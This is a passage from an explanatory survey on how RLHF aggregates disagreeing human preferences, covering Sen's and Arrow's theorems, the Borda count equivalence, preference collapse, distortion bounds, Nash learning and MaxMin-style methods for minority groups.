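| Ann hears support, Ben hears objections | 1 | 4 |
| Both hear objections | 2 | 2 |
| Both hear support | 3 | 3 |
| Ann hears objections, Ben hears support | 4 | 1 |

Ann and Ben each do better by choosing support, whatever the other chooses. They both end up with their third-favorite outcome, although a shared model that raised objections with everyone would have given them both their second. In this case, the shared model is a Pareto improvement over letting users choose, which is the reverse of Gârbacea's claim.

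In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Sen's theorem to RLHF and reaches a conclusion close to Gârbacea's. Mishra argues that no democratic procedure can protect more than one annotator's private ethical preferences from being overridden by the others. One of the paper's examples is a user in a classroom who doesn't want to encounter language they consider racist. Mishra therefore recommends aligning models narrowly with particular groups of users.

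Mishra's main example doesn't produce the paradox. Two annotators rank three possible outputs about a political party: it is fascist, it is not fascist, or its agenda is complicated. From best to worst, annotator A ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and annotator B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Both prefer "complicated" to "fascist". If B is allowed to decide between "not fascist" and "complicated", then "not fascist" comes first without contradiction. A cycle would require both annotators to prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", but B prefers the opposite.

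The theorem holds without this illustration, but it supports less than Mishra concludes. It shows that no rule works for every possible set of preferences, not that any actual group of users will run into a conflict. It also doesn't favour selection over merging. Protected choices make sense only when people can receive different answers, as Ann and Ben do, because an answer given to everyone is no one's private matter. In that setting, protected choices can conflict with Pareto optimality. Narrow alignment protects them by giving up the guarantee that a unanimous preference will prevail.

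### Ways out of the paradox

One standard reply is that people can trade their rights. In the philosopher G. A. Cohen's version of the story, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the two men agree that only Prude will read the book. If each voluntarily gives up his protected choice, it is hard to see whose freedom has suffered. Ann and Ben could likewise agree to hear objections. But each would gain by quietly switching back, so their agreement would need enforcement. Millions of strangers also can't negotiate such an agreement. A shared standard could replace it, but only for people who would have agreed to it.

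Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) reject Sen's account of a right as one person's power to determine how society ranks two complete outcomes. They propose describing rights with a game form, which lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions. Ann then has a right to choose her own setting, but no right to any particular combination of her setting and Ben's. This describes a settings menu better, and respecting rights no longer requires a consistent ranking of outcomes. But Ann and Ben still end up with a result they both like less than another available one.

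A developer could also ignore nosy preferences and count only what people want from their own assistants. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on voting rules than on people's willingness to respect each other's personal choices. Ann and Ben's unanimous preference for a shared model that raises objections would then not count, because it rests on what each wants for the other. But it is hard to tell disapproval from legitimate concern. A developer has good reason to disregard Ann's preference if she simply dislikes the thought of Ben hearing his opinions confirmed. But if she fears that he will vote on one-sided information, she is worried about an effect on herself and everyone else who lives under the result.

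How much this matters in practice depends on which choices a developer protects. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) considers rights that come from a constitution everyone has agreed to. It concludes that if the drafters choose the right actions to protect, such paradoxes will be unlikely, and the losses small when they do occur. By this test, answer length seems a safe choice to protect, while political and sexual content is more likely to cause conflict. Ordinary preference data can't show how large that difference is, because annotators who compare two answers don't indicate whether they mind what other people's assistants say.

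## How standard training turns disagreement into a vote

A comparison also doesn't record how much the difference matters to the annotator. Someone who mildly prefers the short answer and someone who badly needs it click the same button. Fitting one reward model to many people's comparisons resembles holding an election in which the annotators are the voters and the answers are the candidates. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which voting rule this election follows.

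### The Borda count

The rule is the Borda count, which bears the name of Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. An answer's count is the average share of votes it wins against each of the other answers. If there are k possible answers to a question, the count for answer A is

Borda(A) = [P(A beats B) + P(A beats C) + …] / (k − 1)

where P(A beats B) is the share of annotators who prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a fitted Bradley–Terry model gives one answer a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

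One of their examples has three answers and, in effect, three groups of annotators. The first three rows show utilities, meaning how much each answer is worth to a member of the group.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of annotators | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Answer A has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. But B wins 40% of the votes against A and 90% against C. Its average of 65% is higher than A's 60%, so B gets the highest reward. Standard training can therefore fail to give the highest reward to the answer with the highest average utility, even when most annotators prefer that answer to each alternative.

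### Why the fitted rewards follow it

At the best fit, no small change to any single reward would make the annotators' choices more probable. Mathematicians call this the first-order condition, and for answer A it works out as

σ(r_A − r_B) + σ(r_A − r_C) + … = P(A beats B) + P(A beats C) + …

where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the gap between two rewards. The left side adds up the vote shares that the reward model predicts for A, and the right side adds up the shares A really won. The model has to get each answer's total right, but it can be wrong about individual pairs.

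In the example, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. With these rewards, the model predicts that A wins 46% of the votes against B and 74% against C. A actually won 60% against each, so the model gets A's average right but wrongly predicts that most annotators prefer B to A.

To get the theorem, we add half a win to both sides, as if each answer had also tied with itself. The left side is now the same function for every answer, the sum of σ(r − r_c) over all answers c, evaluated at the answer's own reward r. This function increases with r, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it won more votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the theorem by contradiction from the same condition, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives another proof based on derivatives.

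### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes unlimited data, so that the vote shares are exact, and that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often. It also assumes that the reward model can give any answer any reward, which a real neural network can't. Real datasets usually have only a few answers to each question, and the network has to fill the gaps with patterns from other questions. With just two answers, the Borda count is the same as majority rule.

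Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Every annotator valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the annotators valued an option at twice its number and the rest valued it at zero. The average utility keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda count drops there from about 90% to 45%. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count. This confirms the result in a simple setting but doesn't show how closely a reward model for language follows the Borda count.

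The assumption about pairs matters most in practice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the theorem so that the count covers only the answers the developer samples for comparison. If nobody had included C in the example, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40% and received the higher reward. B comes first only because it does well against C, an answer with no chance of winning. A developer can therefore change the winner by changing the list of candidates, even if no annotator changes their mind. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies a similar weakness in rankings of AI models, where strategically choosing which models to enter can improve a model's place under the Borda count.

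### The Pell Grant case

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary company whose AI assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less often.

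Suppose that 80% of the students have high incomes and that a mention of the grant is a small nuisance to them, with a utility of −1. For the other 20% it is worth 20, because it may decide whether they can afford college. The average gain from mentioning the grant is

0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2

But only 20% of the students vote for the mention. The fitted reward for mentioning the grant, relative to saying nothing about it, is

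ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39

so training favours silence.

Most of this loss comes from the company not knowing how much the information was worth to each group, rather than from the lack of per-user selection. If the assistant mentioned the grant only to the students who benefit, the average gain would be 4. A single model that mentioned it to everyone would achieve 3.2, or 80% of that. Relying on students to select a setting is also a problem here, because a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant is unlikely to choose one that brings it up.

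The case also assumes that students vote for the answer that suits them, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think annotators often judge by a criterion instead. A wealthy student asked which answer would be more helpful to applicants in general might well vote for the one with the grant.

### What happens to strong preferences

The fitted reward would still be −1.39 whether the information were worth 2,000 or 0.01 to each low-income student. On these numbers, the mention raises average utility if it is worth more than 4 to each student who needs it, so at 0.01 silence would be the better policy. You can't tell from the votes whether the value is above 4.

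Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the loss more generally. They show that the Borda count amounts to replacing each person's utility for an answer with its percentile among all the answers, then averaging the percentiles. A person's favourite gets the same score whether it is slightly or vastly better than the next answer.

They point out that this can also be a protection, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If a system maximized average utility, a few people with enormous stakes could outweigh everyone else. It would also face Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to comparing one person's gain with another's.

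The Pell Grant calculation assumes that everyone always votes for the answer worth more to them. If people with weak preferences sometimes vote the other way, the votes retain some information about intensity. Suppose each student's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. High-income students, who lose only 1 from the mention, would then vote against it 73% of the time, while low-income students would almost always vote for it. The mention would get about 42% of the votes and a reward of −0.34. It would still lose, but by much less, and it would win if high-income students lost less than about half a unit from it.

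Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank answers exactly as average utility would when hidden context works like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Careless mistakes may come close to meeting this condition. The grant doesn't, because only answers that mention it divide the students sharply.

### Why more comparisons may not help

A better training method can't fully solve the problem if its only data are anonymous comparisons. To prove this, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two populations that vote the same way but have different interests. In both, answer A is worth 0 to everyone.

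| | B's utility for half the people | B's utility for the other half | B's average utility | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

B is the better answer for the first population and A for the second. Because the votes are identical, any method that produces a definite ranking must rank the two answers the same way for both populations, so it will be wrong for at least one of them, even with unlimited data.

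A developer who wanted to recover average utility would need a different kind of data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) builds on an earlier proof that one comparison per user is not enough, and examines how many repeated comparisons would be. Repetition helps if people change their answers more often when they care less, as in the second version of the Pell Grant calculation. If they chose the same answer every time, repetition wouldn't show how strongly they cared.

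According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), comparisons of two answers also can't identify the hidden types of annotator behind the data; that requires rankings of three or more answers. Rankings still don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another, but numerical ratings do. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted to people's actual utilities by ordinary least-squares regression would learn the average. But real ratings are a poor substitute for utilities if people use the scale differently or, as Ghafouri and colleagues found, give the same exchange very different ratings on different occasions. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, uses comparisons and predicts a spread of rewards for each answer instead of a single number.

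### The incentive to misreport

Under the Borda count, voters can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. Suppose five annotators rank three answers from best to worst. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A wins if everyone is honest, but B wins if the two who prefer it pretend that A is worse than C.

| | Honest votes | After two annotators misreport |
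|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% for A | 60% for A |
| A against C | 100% for A | 60% for A |
| B against C | 100% for B | 100% for B |
| Borda count of A | 80% | 60% |
| Borda count of B | 70% | 70% |

A gets the highest reward when everyone votes honestly, but B does when the two annotators falsely claim to like an answer that nobody likes, which is the result they wanted.

Siththaranjan and colleagues regard this incentive as a weakness of RLHF. Paid annotators probably have little reason to exploit it, since most of them judge a small share of the data, don't know how others vote and may never use the finished model. The risk seems greater when a company trains on feedback from its own users, because a group of them could coordinate their votes. The trick also works only with at least three answers. The low-income students in the Pell Grant case had nothing to gain by lying, because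 they were already voting for the mention. Asking for ratings would give them more influence, but it would also give everyone a reason to exaggerate. A student who wanted the grant mentioned could rate the mention 2,000 instead of 20.

### How policy training can enlarge a majority

A reward model fitted to a 60/40 split still reflects the preference of the 40%, because the gap between the two rewards is only ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The next stage of training can nearly eliminate that minority's preference. In the extreme case, the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

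If training did nothing except maximize reward, the policy would always give the answer with the highest reward, even if only 51% of annotators preferred it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model they started with. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and multiply it by a weight, β. The policy that does best under this arrangement gives each answer a probability proportional to

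(starting probability) × e^(reward / β)

A small β means a weak penalty, which magnifies the differences between rewards. With two answers that start out equally probable, and a reward model that matches the vote shares, the majority's answer ends up with these probabilities:

| KL weight β | 51% majority | 60% majority | 80% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 94% |
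| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |

At a weight of 1, the policy reproduces the annotators' vote shares. At 0.1, odds of 60 to 40 are raised to the tenth power, and the majority's answer appears about 98% of the time. At that same weight, the college assistant, with its 80/20 split, would mention the Pell Grant in roughly one in a million answers.

The original model's probabilities can also bias the result, sometimes against the majority. Even with a weight of 1, if the original model gave the majority's answer a 90% probability, the trained policy would give it 93%. If the original model gave it 10%, the trained policy would give it only 14%, although 60% of annotators prefer it.

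It is less clear how often preference collapse happens in practice. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of over 99%. In their own tests, they generated pairs of answers to the same question and compared the probabilities the starting model gave them. One answer often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, which usually makes long answers far less probable than short ones. The test is therefore weak evidence about opinions, since a model can express the same opinion in many ways, and one long text may be very improbable even if the opinion in it is common.

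The 98% figure also depends on a well-calibrated reward model, and Xiao and colleagues note that real ones often overfit their training data. In that case, the KL weight may partly correct the scale of the rewards. But Fang and colleagues found that training the reward model on majority labels widens the gaps before policy training begins.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that encourages varied answers, so that a 60/40 reward leads to a 60/40 policy. Their first version sometimes produced unnatural text, including a long run of the word "thank". A revised version applied the new term only to answers that were likely enough under the starting model. It reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B, two small open models. But on Llama-2-7B, the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and a standard measure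 of output variety fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

Even a perfect match would only partly help the minority, because the model would choose each answer at random in proportion to its support.

### An experiment on combining ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested several ways of combining people's judgments. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five answers each to questions about gender. An uncensored model had written the answers, so some were offensive. Participants rated every answer on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

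The researchers then trained seven open models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. They used direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula directly to the policy, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. On a sample of 50 answers, its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

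| How the researchers combined ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Took one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

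The results support per-user selection less than this may suggest. All five methods aggregate. Even the one that keeps every rating uses the ratings to train one model for everyone. That method also had about three times as many ratings to learn from as the methods that reduced each answer to a single rating. The unanimous method was at a disadvantage because it discarded most of the data.

Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both leave one rating per answer, and averaging reduced toxicity 45% more. But majority voting works badly with three raters and a five-point scale. If the raters choose 1, 4 and 5, no rating is the most common. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, according to the supplement to *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values*, which may be why majority voting did hardly better than taking one person's rating. An odd number of voters can't tie when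 choosing between two answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about majority labels in ordinary preference data.

Ali and colleagues also converted the five-point ratings to coarser scales and retrained the models. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with a choice between agreeing and disagreeing. One would expect this if the strength of people's judgments carries useful information. But the two-way version also left out all the neutral ratings, so part of the difference may come from having less data.

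The experiment used a single scale to measure a quality that most people want less of. Ali and colleagues didn't ask the participants whether they preferred the new models' answers, so the results can't show whether any of the five methods served people with unusual preferences better.

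## Other aggregation rules and what they can guarantee

The complaints about the Borda count concern a single voting rule, so a developer might hope to resolve them by switching to a better one. Voting theory shows how much switching can help.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

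- The rule gives a consistent ranking whatever combination of preferences people have.
- It satisfies Pareto optimality, so an option that everyone prefers to another ranks above it.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Unlike Sen's paradox, the theorem doesn't involve personal rights. Majority voting on each pair of answers shows how the problem arises. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

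A reward model can't return a cycle like this, because it gives each answer a number and numbers always form a ranking. Any developer would also want Pareto optimality and no dictator. Handling every combination of preferences matters less, since real preferences have patterns. For example, if answers differed only in length and every annotator preferred answers closer to their own ideal length, majority votes would never form a cycle.

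Standard training gives up independence because it follows the Borda count. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that a small change in which answers are compared can reverse the order of two answers. In their example, half the users value answers A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4, so B has the highest average. Direct preference optimization ranks B above A when C makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison, but ranks A above B when C makes up 4%. The researchers also estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. These were survey options rather than chatbot answers, but the result suggests that the problem isn't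 limited to invented cases.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings of the options. A developer who knew each answer's utility to each person, on a common scale, could average the utilities and meet every condition. Independence would then mean that the order of A and B depends only on people's utilities for A and B. But averaging requires comparing one person's gain with another's, and anonymous comparisons of answers don't reveal the utilities.

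### How a reward can contradict everyone

Pareto optimality is easy to meet when the reward model can give any answer any reward. If every annotator prefers A to B, A does at least as well as B against every other answer, so the Borda count ranks A above B. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a more limited model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features of each answer. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry training of such a model can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the other.

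Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Two thirds of annotators care only about detail, and a third care only about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 4 |

The annotators compare A, B and C equally often, and each pair splits two to one in favour of the more detailed answer. The best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced, at about 0.94 for A, 0.47 for B and 0 for C. Warmth changes in even steps across the three answers but detail doesn't, so the only weights that produce these rewards are 0 for detail and −0.47 for warmth. The reward model has learned to penalize warmth, which nobody dislikes, because the majority chose the less warm answer in each pair.

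D is more detailed and warmer than C. Every annotator would prefer D, but the model gives it a reward 0.47 lower than C's.

Having annotators compare D with the other answers doesn't always solve the problem. If D had a detail score of 1.01 and a warmth score of 3.01, the best fit would still put it below C, even if the data included a unanimous vote for D over C. C and D are so alike that ranking them correctly hardly improves the fit, whereas the weights greatly affect the fit to the disputed pairs. Ge and colleagues' proof uses the same idea, with six points in a plane, three of them near copies of the others. They also show that majority labels don't help, since any rule that uses only the winner of each pair can violate Pareto optimality in this setting.

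Their alternative starts from the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes. The alternative allows only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From these, it picks the ranking whose top answer has the most wins, then settles each lower place the same way. In the example it would rank the answers A, B, D, C, which a reward based on detail alone can produce. Ge and colleagues offer this as theory and don't claim it outperforms current training.

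### Richer models and better data

Real reward models are neural networks, which are more flexible, but added flexibility does not always remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Pareto optimality can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

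The proofs deliberately position the answers to cause a failure, and more flexible reward models require more answers. For a polynomial of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers. So the results rule out a guarantee but don't show how often trained reward models contradict a unanimous preference. Unanimous preferences are also rare among hundreds of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the unanimity condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. A reward would clearly be wrong if it favoured an answer that was less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another.

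They also prove that Pareto optimality does hold for linear rewards if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the two answers in every pair are equally far apart in feature space. In every comparison among A, B and C in the example above, one answer is more detailed and the other is warmer. Evenly spread data would also include pairs in which one answer is better on both. If the fitted weights then ranked a unanimously preferred answer too low, turning them slightly towards what everyone wants would bring them closer to every annotator's own weights and improve the fit for all of them.

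Hollender and Kraiczy show that covering directions evenly isn't enough when the distances vary, so both parts of the condition matter. A developer can equalize the distances by rescaling, but covering more directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Real data only approximately meets the condition, and how close it has to come is an open question. Even so, adjusting the data is more practical than replacing the training method.

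### How much average utility a rule can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a rule can fall short of the best average utility. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any single policy could achieve to the average the rule delivers. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the best possible average, and 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

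They put all utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by β. (This β measures how consistently people choose and has nothing to do with the KL weight.) At β = 5, someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

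(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5 this is about 2.53, so the best possible guarantee is 39% of the achievable average. Adding annotators doesn't raise this guarantee, because the bound holds even with unlimited data.

To see why, suppose that about 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other answers and nothing from A. The few who value A vote for it 99.3% of the time, and the rest vote against it 51.2% of the time. These votes cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. A is worth 2.53 times as much as any other answer on average, but the data would look the same whichever answer was the valuable one, so no rule can identify it from the votes. The loss arises because votes understate strong preferences. When a difference in utility is 100 times as large, a person's votes move only about 39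 times as far from an even split.

If each person makes several comparisons, a sophisticated rule might find A from the pattern in individual choices. The bound then applies only to rules that also rarely choose an answer that loses to all the others. Most standard voting rules meet this condition.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It uses no reward model and looks for a policy that no other policy beats, meaning that annotators prefer its answer to any other policy's answer to the same question at least half the time on average. In the three-way cycle above, that policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

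Gölz and colleagues derive the guarantee from this property. The Nash policy must win at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility, and a policy that delivered less than 39% of that utility couldn't do so at β = 5. Their results at that value are:

| Method | No limit on moving away from the starting model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | 2.53 | 2.53 |
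| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| RLHF | Above 2.53, at most 6.42 | No comparable guarantee |

With a KL constraint, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β, and it is unbounded for some ways of choosing which pairs of answers to compare.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

At β = 5, B beats C in 3.6% of comparisons, because of the small group, and A beats C in 3.2%. If nearly all comparisons involve C, B will get a higher reward than A. This does no harm as long as the policy can choose C, which is the best answer. But if the starting model almost never produces C and the KL limit keeps C rare, RLHF has to choose between A and B, and it picks B even though A is worth more than six times as much on average. Nash learning avoids this error because it uses the direct vote between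 A and B.

With these numbers, the example works only if C appears in comparisons over 100 times as often as A or B, but almost never in the starting model's own answers. Annotators often compare answers that the starting model produced, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. Their proofs show that Nash learning has the better guarantee, but not that it would please users more in practice.

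Nash learning also does little for minorities. When there are only two answers and no KL limit, it always gives the one with more votes. In the Pell Grant case it would never mention the grant, because the answer that does gets only about 42% of the votes even when students choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. With utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, leaving out the grant achieves a fifth of the best possible average utility. That is within the guarantee, because the students' choices correspond to a β of 20, for which the bound is a factor of 10.

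Distortion also compares a method only with the best single policy. Suppose half of users get 1 from a short answer and 0 from a long one, and the other half the reverse. Any single policy then has an average utility of 0.5, so every rule has a perfect distortion of 1. Per-user selection would give everyone 1 if it always identified the right answer. Low distortion is therefore evidence that a developer has merged preferences well, but it doesn't show whether the developer should have merged them.

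### Helping the worst-off group

A developer may care more about the group that a shared model serves worst than about the average. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) chooses the policy that maximizes the lowest expected reward among the groups, with the usual KL penalty.

To find the groups, the method starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats the last two steps. It still trains one policy for everybody. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and trains the policy towards that group's reward model.

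In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones. This case is favourable to MaxMin because a review can easily be both positive and short.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model, with GPT-4 playing annotators from three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices correctly 72% of the time and the minority's only 42%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model when judging as the group that was the minority in the unequal splits.

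| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, groups equal in size | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues emphasize MaxMin's lead of 10 to 15 points over a single reward fitted to unequal groups. But they fitted MaxMin's reward models to groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is the middle row, where the lead is 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test questions, the margin of error for each figure is about as large as that lead. The other group in each pair also did slightly better under MaxMin than under a single reward with equal groups, so there is no sign that the gain harmed it.

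### When the minority is small

MaxMin learns each group's reward only from that group's annotators, so it has the least data for the groups it is most meant to protect. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin came close to treating the groups equally only once the minority reached about 20%. Their alternative keeps the MaxMin objective but changes the reward models. A shared layer trained on all groups' data can capture what people have in common, and each group has its own weights on top.

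They compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, everyone valued brevity, but the minority mainly wanted a positive tone. For the mathematics problems, everyone cared somewhat about correctness, but the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted the reasoning spelled out. A higher score means the answers better met the minority's wishes.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
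|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained with the groups' true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so both methods miss much of the minority's potential gain. SharedRep scores higher than MaxMin wherever the minority is 10% or smaller, but on mathematics MaxMin scores higher at 15%. MaxMin's mathematics score is also lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which suggests that some of the variation comes from the training runs rather than from group size. Mukherjee and colleagues assumed that the developer already knew each annotator's group. They also gave the groups a common preference that SharedRep could use, so a minority that shared little with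 everyone else would gain less.

### Comparing gains or levels

A rule that helps the worst-off group has to identify that group, which can't be done from comparisons. Comparisons show how much better one answer is than another for a group, but not how well off the group is to begin with. These starting levels decide the outcome in the Pell Grant case. Suppose that the utilities are the same as before, and that high-income students start at a level of 50 and low-income students at 10.

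| | High-income students | Low-income students | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from the mention | −1 | 20 | −1 |
| Level with silence | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Level with the mention | 49 | 30 | 30 |

MaxMin gives opposite answers on the same votes depending on whether it compares gains or levels. If it compares gains, it rejects the mention, because the high-income students lose 1 and nobody loses anything from silence. Their trivial loss outweighs a large benefit to the low-income students. If it compares levels, it chooses the mention, because the low-income students are the worse-off group either way and the mention raises them from 10 to 30.

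Bradley–Terry training fixes only the gaps between a group's rewards, not their levels. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) handles this explicitly by choosing a baseline policy and requiring every reward to have the same average under it. If the baseline is silence, this amounts to comparing gains. The paper also describes a family of rules between the average and the worst case, in which a single number controls how much the lowest rewards count. Every rule in the family except the average still depends on where each group's rewards start. A developer who wants to compare levels has to get them from another source, such as income data, and defend that choice.

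### Which averages comparisons can support

Shirali and colleagues generalize this point. They call a way of combining groups' rewards well defined if it ranks the answers identically for every set of rewards that fits the preference data. Under mild assumptions, only weighted sums are well defined. Adding ten to one group's rewards raises the weighted sum by the same amount for every answer, so the ranking doesn't change. But this shift can change which group has the lowest reward, which rules out MaxMin. The shift also rules out Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' utilities together.

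Choosing the weights is still a moral decision. Shirali and colleagues think weighting everyone equally is natural, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Their result also uses the formula that links rewards to choices to set the scale of each group's rewards. A group whose members choose more consistently is therefore treated as caring more, even if they don't actually care more.

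Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average. Shirali and colleagues also extend this proof to a broad class of formulas, including Bradley–Terry, and then show that the average can be recovered with extra information, for example by having a member of every group judge every pair and keeping only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose B is worth 3 more than A to one group and 1 less to the other. By the Bradley–Terry formula, both representatives choose B 25.6% of the time and both choose A 3.5% of the time. The ratio is about 7.4, or e², and the exponent is the sum of the two differences, 3 − 1, so unanimous votes reveal the total even though the groups disagree.

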